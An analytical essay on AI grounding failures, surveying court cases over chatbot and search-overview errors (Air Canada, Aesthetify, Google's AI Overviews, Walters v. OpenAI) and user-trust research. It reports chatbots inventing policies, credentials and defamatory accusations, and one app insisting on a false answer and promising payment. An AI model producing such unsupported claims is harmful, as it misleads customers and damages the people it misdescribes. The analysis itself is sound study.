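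Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed, and in February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee also pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

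The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page, but it is not public whether the chatbot had access to that page. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Many support chatbots at the time displayed replies that staff had written in advance. If this one did, an employee had written wrong or outdated text and the software repeated it accurately. The decision does not establish that a language model was involved, although people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination.

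To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that doing so cost them money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for the whole site.

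The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

Moffatt had learned by telephone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way. With taxes and charges, Rivers calculated, the flights should have cost 979.48 Canadian dollars instead of $1,630.36, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

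Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. The decision therefore leaves open whether clear terms could protect a company from liability for what its chatbot tells customers.

### A support bot, news summaries and a city's advice service

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI features. In April 2025, some of its users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support and received a reply signed "Sam", which said that each subscription covered only one device as a security measure. "Sam" was an AI system, and the company had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, and some users cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said that a change to the login system had probably caused the logouts.

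The company has not published which documents the bot had. If the bot had the subscription terms, it probably added the device limit without support from them, because terms rarely list restrictions that do not exist. The invented rule also fitted the user's complaint closely, so a language model would be likely to generate it.

Apple's notification summaries condense the notifications on a user's phone, so the supplied context is known. In December 2024, a summary of several BBC alerts included "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was in custody, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, and the BBC had not reported that he shot himself. A month earlier, the software had summarized a New York Times alert about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested". A warrant doesn't rule out a later arrest, so strictly this was an unsupported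 addition, but it misled readers as badly as a contradiction would have.

In January 2025, Apple's summary of a BBC alert said that Luke Littler had won the darts world championship, when the BBC had reported only that he had won his semi-final. Littler won the final soon afterwards, so the statement became true, but the alert had not supported it. The summaries appeared under the news organisations' names, and the BBC complained to Apple. Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps that month.

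New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to advise business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI services and, according to the city, used information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. Its answers stated that landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York City.

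These answers misstated the law. The passages the software retrieved for them are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the search missed the relevant rule or found it and the model didn't use it. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings.

### Invented medical titles on a clinic's website

A German judgment of 12 May 2026 gives more detail about a chatbot's sources. Aesthetify, which sells Botox and other cosmetic treatments, had a website chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. The company's managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", neither of whom has completed specialist training.

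On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were, praised their experience and offered an appointment. In response to two further questions, it also called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that don't exist in Germany. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company for misleading advertising.

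According to Aesthetify, an outside firm had built the chatbot using only the contents of a vector database, such as the company's website texts and its answers to common questions. The association said it could not confirm this. Both sides agreed that these texts contained no false information about the directors' qualifications, so the chatbot added the titles without support from them. It is less clear where the titles came from. The site had at some point advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic, and the chatbot may have attached one of these to the directors. The user's question also contained the first title.

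The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the company had chosen to use and could control. It rejected the company's argument that the chatbot worked autonomously and its statements were therefore not the company's own conduct. It also rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen the statements, since people choosing a cosmetic doctor would obviously ask about qualifications. After the association complained, the company had added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from replies. The court reasoned that since these changes had been easy to make afterwards, the company could have made them before launch.

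(The filter presumably also stops the chatbot from mentioning any real specialists at the clinic, a typical cost of blocking a word instead of checking a claim.)

Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate. The court found no evidence for this. It thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they believe machines make fewer mistakes. It also thought a company that expected its customers to distrust a chatbot would be unlikely to install one. The court left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

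The court ordered Aesthetify to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 if it did not, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026.

### Google's overview of two Munich publishers

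Sixteen days later, a regional court in Munich issued the most detailed ruling on a search overview (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house, which has 12 imprints and an online shop, and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google's search box, the software suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

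On 20 January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Another on 26 January began, "Yes, there are indications of scams". Both then listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. Both cited a law firm's article that warns about a different company and does not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers resubmitted the complaint through its online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

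The overviews mixed several kinds of error, which the court examined one by one.

| Statement about the publishers | What the sources contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They are connected with certain other companies | No linked page made the connection | Forbidden |
| The publishing house bills people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place | The law firm's article, about a different company | Forbidden |
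| They lure customers into subscriptions without their knowledge | Customer reviews complained about service and orders, but not about this | Forbidden |
| They demand payment from people who have paid, and cannot be reached by telephone | Possibly some customers' reviews | Forbidden |
| They work with a particular debt collector | The court did not examine this | Allowed, because the publishers had not shown it was false |
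| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a disreputable way | The overviews did not contain this statement | Request refused |

The first and third statements are unsupported additions. The second is an accusation from a source, applied to the wrong company. The fourth may have been at least partly grounded, because Google submitted critical reviews and forum posts about the publishers.

### Whose statement an overview is

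German law distinguishes between someone who makes an unlawful statement and someone who only helps to spread it. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice put ordinary search engines in the second group. It reasoned that nobody could find anything on the internet without them, and that an operator can't investigate every page it lists. An operator therefore has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to its overviews because they also just displayed other people's information.

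LG München I held that the overviews were Google's own statements. They answered the question with "Yes", arranged the material under headings that appeared in none of the sources, and gave advice, rather than merely listing pages. Most importantly, the court said, they contained statements that were not in the search results at all. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or reported that they kept switching names. The court held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone controlled its algorithms.

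The court also considered what Google could reasonably check. An operator can compare its overview with the source pages, even though it may be unable to find out whether those pages are true. This comparison is a test of grounding, and an automatic checker could have flagged both the invented connection and the accusation taken from the article about another company. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the court found that Google had neither explained this claim nor supported it with evidence.

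The court also did not accept that overviews need the same protection as search engines. It reasoned that links alone make the internet usable and that overviews are an added convenience.

Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court assumed for the sake of argument that both points were true, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page. An overview is likewise complete in itself, and these overviews gave no hint that they might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link.

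The court left open whether an operator has to check an overview only after someone complains. It did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. But the court ruled that the duty is not limited to obvious violations. People whom an overview misdescribes cannot sue the owners of the linked pages, who never made the statement, so they would have no adequate protection if Google had to act only on obvious violations.

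For these reasons, Google could not use the EU Digital Services Act's exemption for services that store other people's content.

### Why a source was not enough

Several accusations in the overviews may have come from real customer reviews, but Google still had to show that they were probably true because they were damaging factual claims. The court did not accept anonymous reviews as evidence of that. Google had made the claims its own by rewording them. Under this reasoning, an overview that accurately repeats a false source can be unlawful even though it would pass a grounding test. The court did not have to decide whether an overview that clearly attributes such complaints to reviewers would be unlawful.

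The court considered it an opinion to say that the publishers were known for dubious practices. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but this one lost that protection because it rested mainly on the invented connection with other companies. The court also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it as part of a commercial service, so it did not express anyone's belief.

The court refused two of the publishers' requests. Working with a debt collector is not in itself disreputable, so the publishers had to provide evidence that this claim was false, and their sworn statement did not address it. The last item in the table was at most a conclusion that readers might draw from the overviews, and the court would not forbid a reader's own opinion.

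The judgment is a preliminary injunction, based on evidence that makes a claim credible without fully proving it. The publishers had provided a sworn statement on the central point, that the connection did not exist, and Google had offered nothing substantial against it. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition. By the April hearing, its overviews had changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court granted the injunction anyway because Google had given no binding promise and its software might produce the old text again.

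Google announced in June that it would appeal. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable When* (2026) reports that the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that the great majority of overviews are accurate. No decision on an appeal has become public.

### Other German cases about AI search

In September 2026, a court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, the part of Google Search in which a model writes longer answers. A lawyer, Pfitzer (2026), describes the case in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. A doctor had recently left a professorship at a university hospital. A colleague told him what appeared when someone searched for his name with the German word for suspension from work. According to the answer, he had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had been involved in several employment lawsuits. All of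 this concerned another former professor.

The model had apparently combined one man's name with another's record, but it isn't public which pages it had retrieved or how clearly they identified the person. The doctor asked Google to delete the text the same day. Google declined, and still did not delete it after a lawyer's letter. The court issued a preliminary order on 24 September, less than four weeks after the colleague's warning.

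The judges remarked that Google could have used its own AI to check the doctor's objections, and that the AI would have identified the statements as false. This check is weaker than comparing an answer with its sources, because a model may also confirm an unfounded objection.

German courts have rejected some claims over AI search answers. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI overview could be unlawful, but dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. In Berlin, a perfume company objected to AI answers about imitations of its scents and lost for reasons unrelated to whether the answers were true. Its trade mark claims failed, and the court rejected its competition law claims because it did not regard the perfume company and the search company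 as competitors, as kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* reports.

### An accusation in ChatGPT

Two legal claims over answers from general-purpose chatbots failed. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor-in-chief of the website AmmoLand, used ChatGPT while writing about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl pasted in sections of the complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT summarized them "accurately", according to the court's order as quoted by AEI, a think tank.

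Riehl then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), ChatGPT first replied that it was not connected to the internet and could not read online documents. After Riehl tried repeatedly, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement and identified him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters.

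ChatGPT had therefore reported the supplied text correctly but invented the contents of the linked document, including the accusation, and presented them as a summary. Retrieval played no part because the program could not open the link.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the judge, Tracie Cason, found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to the order as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Riehl also already knew about ChatGPT's errors and the lawsuit it summarized, and found within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

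Walters would have lost even if a reader could have believed the accusation. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that the judge found Walters could not meet this standard.

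OpenAI and Google both argued that users know AI makes mistakes, but only OpenAI succeeded. This is partly because the courts considered different readers. The Georgia court considered one experienced journalist who had just seen several warnings, while the Munich court considered anyone who might glance at a search page. The legal tests also differed, since a German court can forbid a false statement without finding anyone at fault, but Walters had to prove fault. The two outcomes are therefore weak evidence that courts hold consumer products to a stricter standard than general chat.

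### A chatbot that promised compensation

The other failed claim came before the Hangzhou Internet Court in China. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used an AI app to look up a university for a sibling's application. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports that the app invented a campus, while City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* says it gave the wrong location for the main one.

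When Liang objected, the app maintained that its information was correct. Its replies included a promise to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The app acknowledged the mistake only after Liang supplied official admissions documents. Liang then sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

The error was a false statement about the world. No report of the case mentions Liang supplying a document before the first answer, so the answer is not known to have contradicted any supplied text. The app's later promise also had no basis and was built on its earlier mistake.

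The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It held that an AI system is not a legal person, so the app's promise of compensation was not binding. It also classed the app's answers as a service, not a product, according to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*. Liang therefore had to show that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused concrete damage. The developer's warnings about mistakes and its technical measures to reduce them counted in its favour.

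Air Canada's chatbot had also offered money that the company did not intend to pay. The tribunal did not treat that offer as a binding promise either. It awarded damages because the airline had been careless with information about its own fares and Moffatt had relied on that information when buying tickets. Liang had asked a general-purpose app about a university that the app's developer did not run, and could not show a comparable loss.

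## Do grounding failures matter more in consumer products than in general chat?

Moffatt won money from an airline, while Walters and Liang won nothing from AI developers. Three cases under different laws can't show whether grounding failures matter more in consumer-facing products than in general chat. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. The product promises answers from particular sources, so an answer that leaves those sources breaks the promise even if it is true.
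2. On prices, policies and terms, the company's own document largely settles what is true, so an ungrounded statement is usually false.
3. Customers act on the answer, and the company speaks through it.
4. Users rarely check answers, and citations or a company's name make them trust an answer more.
5. The company holds the sources, so it can check the answer.

"Matter more" can mean that each failure does more harm, that the failures do more harm in total, or that the company is more to blame for them.

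### The promise to answer from particular sources

Someone using the chat on a shop's website expects to learn the shop's rules. If the assistant says that the station branch takes returns and the page doesn't mention that branch, the customer gets a guess that looks like shop policy. Ariana Martino, a data scientist at Yext, similarly says in Communications of the ACM's *LLM Hallucinations* that a company needs information that is true "in the particular context that they're working in", not just true. Yext manages businesses' information online, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

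One objection is that customers don't care where a true statement comes from. A customer who wants to return a kettle is better off knowing about the station branch than reading "I don't know". If the branch takes the kettle, the broken promise has harmed nobody.

That seems right for a single true addition. But an assistant that adds details freely will also add false ones, and neither the customer nor the assistant's software can tell which are which. How much the promise matters therefore depends on how often the additions are false.

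In some tasks, general assistants are also expected to answer from supplied text. If a user pastes in the shop's page and asks what it says about returns, an answer that mentions the station branch departs from the request in the same way.

### Whether the company's document settles the answer

A shop sets its own time limit for returns, so if its current page lists 30 days and the assistant gives 60, no outside fact could make the assistant right. Cao and colleagues found that about half of the added details were true, but they studied national news, which models have far more information about than they do about a shop's return policy.

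When a model adds details about a shop's terms that aren't in the supplied context, they are often guesses based on what other shops do. If 40% of shops send out free returns labels and the model always mentions one, it will be wrong about the other 60%. Such guesses are less accurate the more shops' rules differ, which is also when customers most need to ask.

The premise is weaker for unsupported additions than for contradictions, because a page can leave things out. The shop's page omits the station branch, even though that branch takes returns. Pages also go out of date. The law also limits what a shop can decide, so a "no cash" notice doesn't make it legal for a New York City shop to refuse cash.

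It doesn't hold at all for many search overviews, because a stranger's web page doesn't establish whether a publisher is honest or how to keep cheese on a pizza.

Many questions that people ask in general chat have definitive answers in official documents. A government page states who can claim a benefit in Scotland, just as a shop's page states its returns policy. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated rules as current, and several chatbots gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

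### Acting on an answer that comes from the company

People usually consult a shop's AI assistant because they are about to buy, return or complain. A wrong answer can lead directly to a decision, as when Moffatt bought two full-price tickets. The company is also answerable for what it says about its own terms. The Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot, and the Munich court treated Google's overviews as Google's own statements.

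This responsibility protects customers, though. Moffatt recovered the difference in fares, while Liang, who relied on a general-purpose app, recovered nothing. Making a company pay for its assistant's errors raises the company's cost per error but can reduce the customer's loss.

The protection has limits, since Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing about $800, and few people would do that over £5 of postage. Still, failures matter more to the company because it is responsible for them. Whether they also matter more to customers depends on whether customers rely on a company's assistant more than on a general one.

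### How well people judge answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a right answer from a wrong one by its wording. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the participants could not see.

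The table gives the AUC, here the chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one (0.5 is guessing).

| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models. In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that varied in length and certainty. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer without helping them spot errors, while explanations that began "I am not sure" made them less confident. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's estimates were more accurate.

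In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these agreed with the model's. Agreeing was reasonable, because when participants overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The questions were hard and most participants weren't experts, so the 82% probably overstates how readily a customer accepts an answer about something familiar. However, a returns policy is unfamiliar to the customers who ask about it.

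### Whether citations raise trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed text from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. The topics ranged from gun control to vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the text with reference links and some without, and the researchers randomly replaced some of the links with invalid or invented ones. Participants then rated the text on qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

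Invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones, though only three of the nine topics showed a significant increase when analyzed separately. Highlighting low-confidence text lowered trust, whether or not high-confidence text was highlighted too.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 303 people each asked ten questions. ChatGPT's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. The paper reports that even the random links raised trust.

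The two experiments had different results for bad citations. Ding's participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, while Li and Aral found no difference. A random link taken from another question is often clearly off-topic, so readers could spot it from the address. An invented reference on the right subject looks real until someone opens it. Readers would find it even harder to notice when an assistant cites the wrong passage of the right policy page.

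### How often people check

Few people open the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% without one. They also stopped browsing altogether more often after visiting a page with an overview (26%) than one without (16%).

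The true figure for cited sources may be somewhat above 1%, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, so some users may have seen different links.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses browsing records from desktop computers to compare ChatGPT with Google. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine assistants. They had asked the students to judge whether the answers were accurate, which should have encouraged them to check. The table lists the results alongside the others.

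| Setting | Share in which people followed or checked a link |
|---|---|
| Visits to Google pages with an AI Overview, March 2025 | 1% clicked a cited source |
| ChatGPT messages, July 2025 | 1.3% led to an outside site |
| ChatGPT sessions, October 2024 to July 2025 | 5.4% led to an outside site |
| Answers with citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment | 9.8% |
| ChatGPT answers that the 12 students judged | about 12% |

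These rates don't measure gullibility, because many ChatGPT messages ask for a draft or a translation, which don't need a source, and some people check elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened.

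Some participants checked almost everything and others never checked. Whether someone checked depended more on personal traits, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, than on the answer. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict getting the answer right. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, and people who trusted chatbots more did worse.

A user who wants to check an answer may find few citations. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that passages with a citation made up a median of 39% of the text in 274 product recommendations from Google's Gemini. The rest may well be accurate, but the reader has no link to follow. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews on health questions (9%) cited nothing. Overviews were less likely to cite sources as questions became longer, more complex and riskier.

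These studies are good evidence that users seldom catch grounding failures. But they are about search engines and general assistants, so they give little support to the claim that users catch fewer failures in a shop's assistant than in general chat. None of the experiments tested whether putting a company's name above the answer raises trust. The Hamm court thought that many customers trust a clinic's chatbot, which is plausible, but it did not measure this. By contrast, Li and Aral found that participants trusted the same text less when they believed AI had written it, although that result weakened in one of the statistical checks. A shop that labels its assistant as AI may therefore lose some of the trust that its name brings.

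### Whether the company can check

A shop's staff know which page its assistant should follow, so they can write a few hundred questions about returns, run them whenever the page or the model changes, and read the answers. They can also have a second model compare each live answer with the page.

A general assistant that answers from parametric knowledge has no supplied text to check the answer against. Its developer can withhold answers that the model is unsure of, but this also removes correct ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers. Of 1,000 questions, the model would have answered 750 correctly. With uncertain answers withheld, it gives fewer than 375 right answers and about 20 wrong ones, and declines the rest.

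When a general assistant searches the web, its developer has the retrieved pages and could compare the answer with them, as the shop could with its own documents. The Munich court expected Google to do this. A large developer is also better at it than a shop that rents a model and has no engineers. But checkers raise false alarms, and comparing an answer with a page won't show that the page is out of date.

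The shop's remaining advantage is its narrow subject. It can list most of the questions customers ask about returns, and it can correct its own returns page. The developer of a general assistant can do neither, because users may ask about anything and the websites belong to other people. If the shop could afford the testing, an undetected error about returns is therefore harder for it to excuse.

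### General chat has more users and also searches the web

The best argument against the claim is the scale of general chat use. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate from 2025 that about 10% of the world's adults use ChatGPT at least weekly and that a quarter of their queries seek information. People ask general assistants about symptoms, tenancy disputes and pensions. A wrong drug dose can do far more damage than an invented returns label, and no shop is responsible for the answer. Even if each failure in a shop's assistant did more harm than a similar one in general chat, the total harm from general chat could easily be larger.

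General assistants also have grounding failures, because many now answer from web pages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

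| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Many of the faults are grounding failures. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini wrote that those on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity put quotation marks around words that a trade union leader had not used. ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope a month after he died, and its cited sources included the Wikipedia page of the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

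The 31% covers more than grounding failures, because the sourcing category also includes answers with no source and claims that nobody could verify. The prompts asked for the broadcaster's own material "where possible". Ordinary users seldom ask for this, and it may have led the assistants to attach unsuitable links. The raters worked for the broadcasters and had an interest in how assistants treat their journalism. On the narrower measure of accuracy, 20% of answers had significant problems, and the four assistants had similar rates, from 18% to 22%.

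The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so EBU could compare the BBC's answers from both rounds. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The real improvement may be larger, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. The assistants refused 0.5% of questions across all the broadcasters (17 of 3,113), compared with 3% in the first BBC round.

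Newer models do better on a different set of news questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 was right 85.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%. Across the six models tested, citing more often did not go with higher accuracy, so users can't judge a model's accuracy by how often it gives links.

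General assistants can also damage the organisations they name. In a BBC survey that accompanied the EBU study, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Like the shop, a broadcaster in this position is blamed for the answer, but it cannot test or correct the assistant.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They asked chatbots and search engines about falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and the AI summaries above search results did worse. This favours the claim that grounding failures matter more in consumer products, since it shows that a search product can mislead more than general chat does on the same subject. But the test does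 not show that grounding failures are the cause, because a summary that accurately repeats a propaganda site is grounded.

### When answers beyond the documents are better

A customer who has bought a kettle may ask the shop's assistant how to remove limescale. The shop's pages don't cover this, but almost any model could tell the customer to use white vinegar and rinse the kettle afterwards. An assistant restricted to the pages couldn't answer. Such questions are common in product advice, recipes and software help, and an answer the pages don't support is usually harmless and often what the customer wanted.

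Strict grounding also makes a model repeat errors in its documents. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting how often a model gives up a right answer after reading a text altered to support a wrong one, much as *ClashEval* (Wu and colleagues) did. If a model first answered 800 questions correctly and then gave up 200 of those answers, its "misleading rate" would be 25%. Ordinary accuracy scores don't show this rate, because they count the abandoned answers together with questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

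A third drawback of strictness is that it leads to refusals. The legal tool that drew only on its provider's own articles did not give a complete answer to 62% of test questions.

These drawbacks are a reason not to apply one rule to everything the assistant says, but strict grounding still suits the shop's own terms, because the model has no better source for them than the page. A shop could require the assistant to base statements about prices, returns and guarantees on the shop's pages, and let it use general knowledge for questions about limescale if it says that it is doing so.

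### The same invented label in both settings

Suppose a customer is deciding whether to order a kettle online, and an assistant says that the shop sends out free returns labels. The customer orders it, changes their mind and has to pay £5 in postage. The expected cost to customers of this error, per question asked, is

*L* × *R* × *C* × (1 − *K*)

where *L* is the likelihood that the answer contains the error, *R* the chance that the customer relies on it, *C* the cost and *K* the chance that someone corrects it in time.

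The shop's assistant has the returns page in its prompt, so it should make the error less often than a general assistant that answers from what it learned in training. The difference is smaller if the general assistant searches the web and finds the page.

**Reliance.** The customer probably relies more on the shop's own assistant than on a general chatbot, since the label looks like an offer from the shop. This is the least certain of the four points.

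The postage is £5 in both cases, but the customer has a better claim to a refund if the shop's assistant made the mistake, and the shop then bears more of the cost.

The shop can correct its own assistant's mistake, because it can read the conversations, notice the mention of the label and write to everyone who was told about it. It can't do this with a general assistant because it never sees what that assistant says about the shop.

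The following numbers are invented, and show only how the factors interact.

| | Shop that reads its logs | Shop that doesn't | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the error | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Customer relies on it | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Someone corrects it in time | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Cost per error | £2.25 | £3.60 | £2.80 |
| Cost per 1,000 questions | £45 | £72 | £168 |

With these numbers, an error does more harm in the shop's assistant than in general chat only if the shop doesn't look for it. Per question, general chat does more harm whether or not the shop looks for the error, because general chat makes it more often. Different guesses would change the order, and nobody has measured reliance or correction for the same error in both settings.

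What a question is about can easily matter more than where it is asked. If an assistant wrongly says that a £40 kettle bought on sale can be returned, the customer loses eight times as much as they would from a £5 mistake, whether they asked in a consumer product or in general chat.

### The version of the claim that survives

Grounding failures arguably matter more in consumer products when a company decides a fact, keeps a current document about it and offers an assistant to explain it. An ungrounded statement about that fact is more likely to be false than an unsupported detail in a general answer. The company is also more to blame for it, because it could have tested the assistant on that document and chose to let it answer on the company's behalf.

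This covers returns, fares, prices and guarantees, but not a shop assistant's advice on limescale. It only partly covers search overviews. The search company is responsible for publishing an overview and can compare it with its sources, but those sources often don't settle what is true.

The evidence doesn't show that a customer loses more from each failure on a company's website than in general chat, and it gives no reason to think that failures on company websites do more harm in total. A general assistant that reads the shop's page and misstates the 30-day limit misleads the customer just as badly as the shop's own chatbot would, but in that case the shop did not make the statement and had no chance to correct it.
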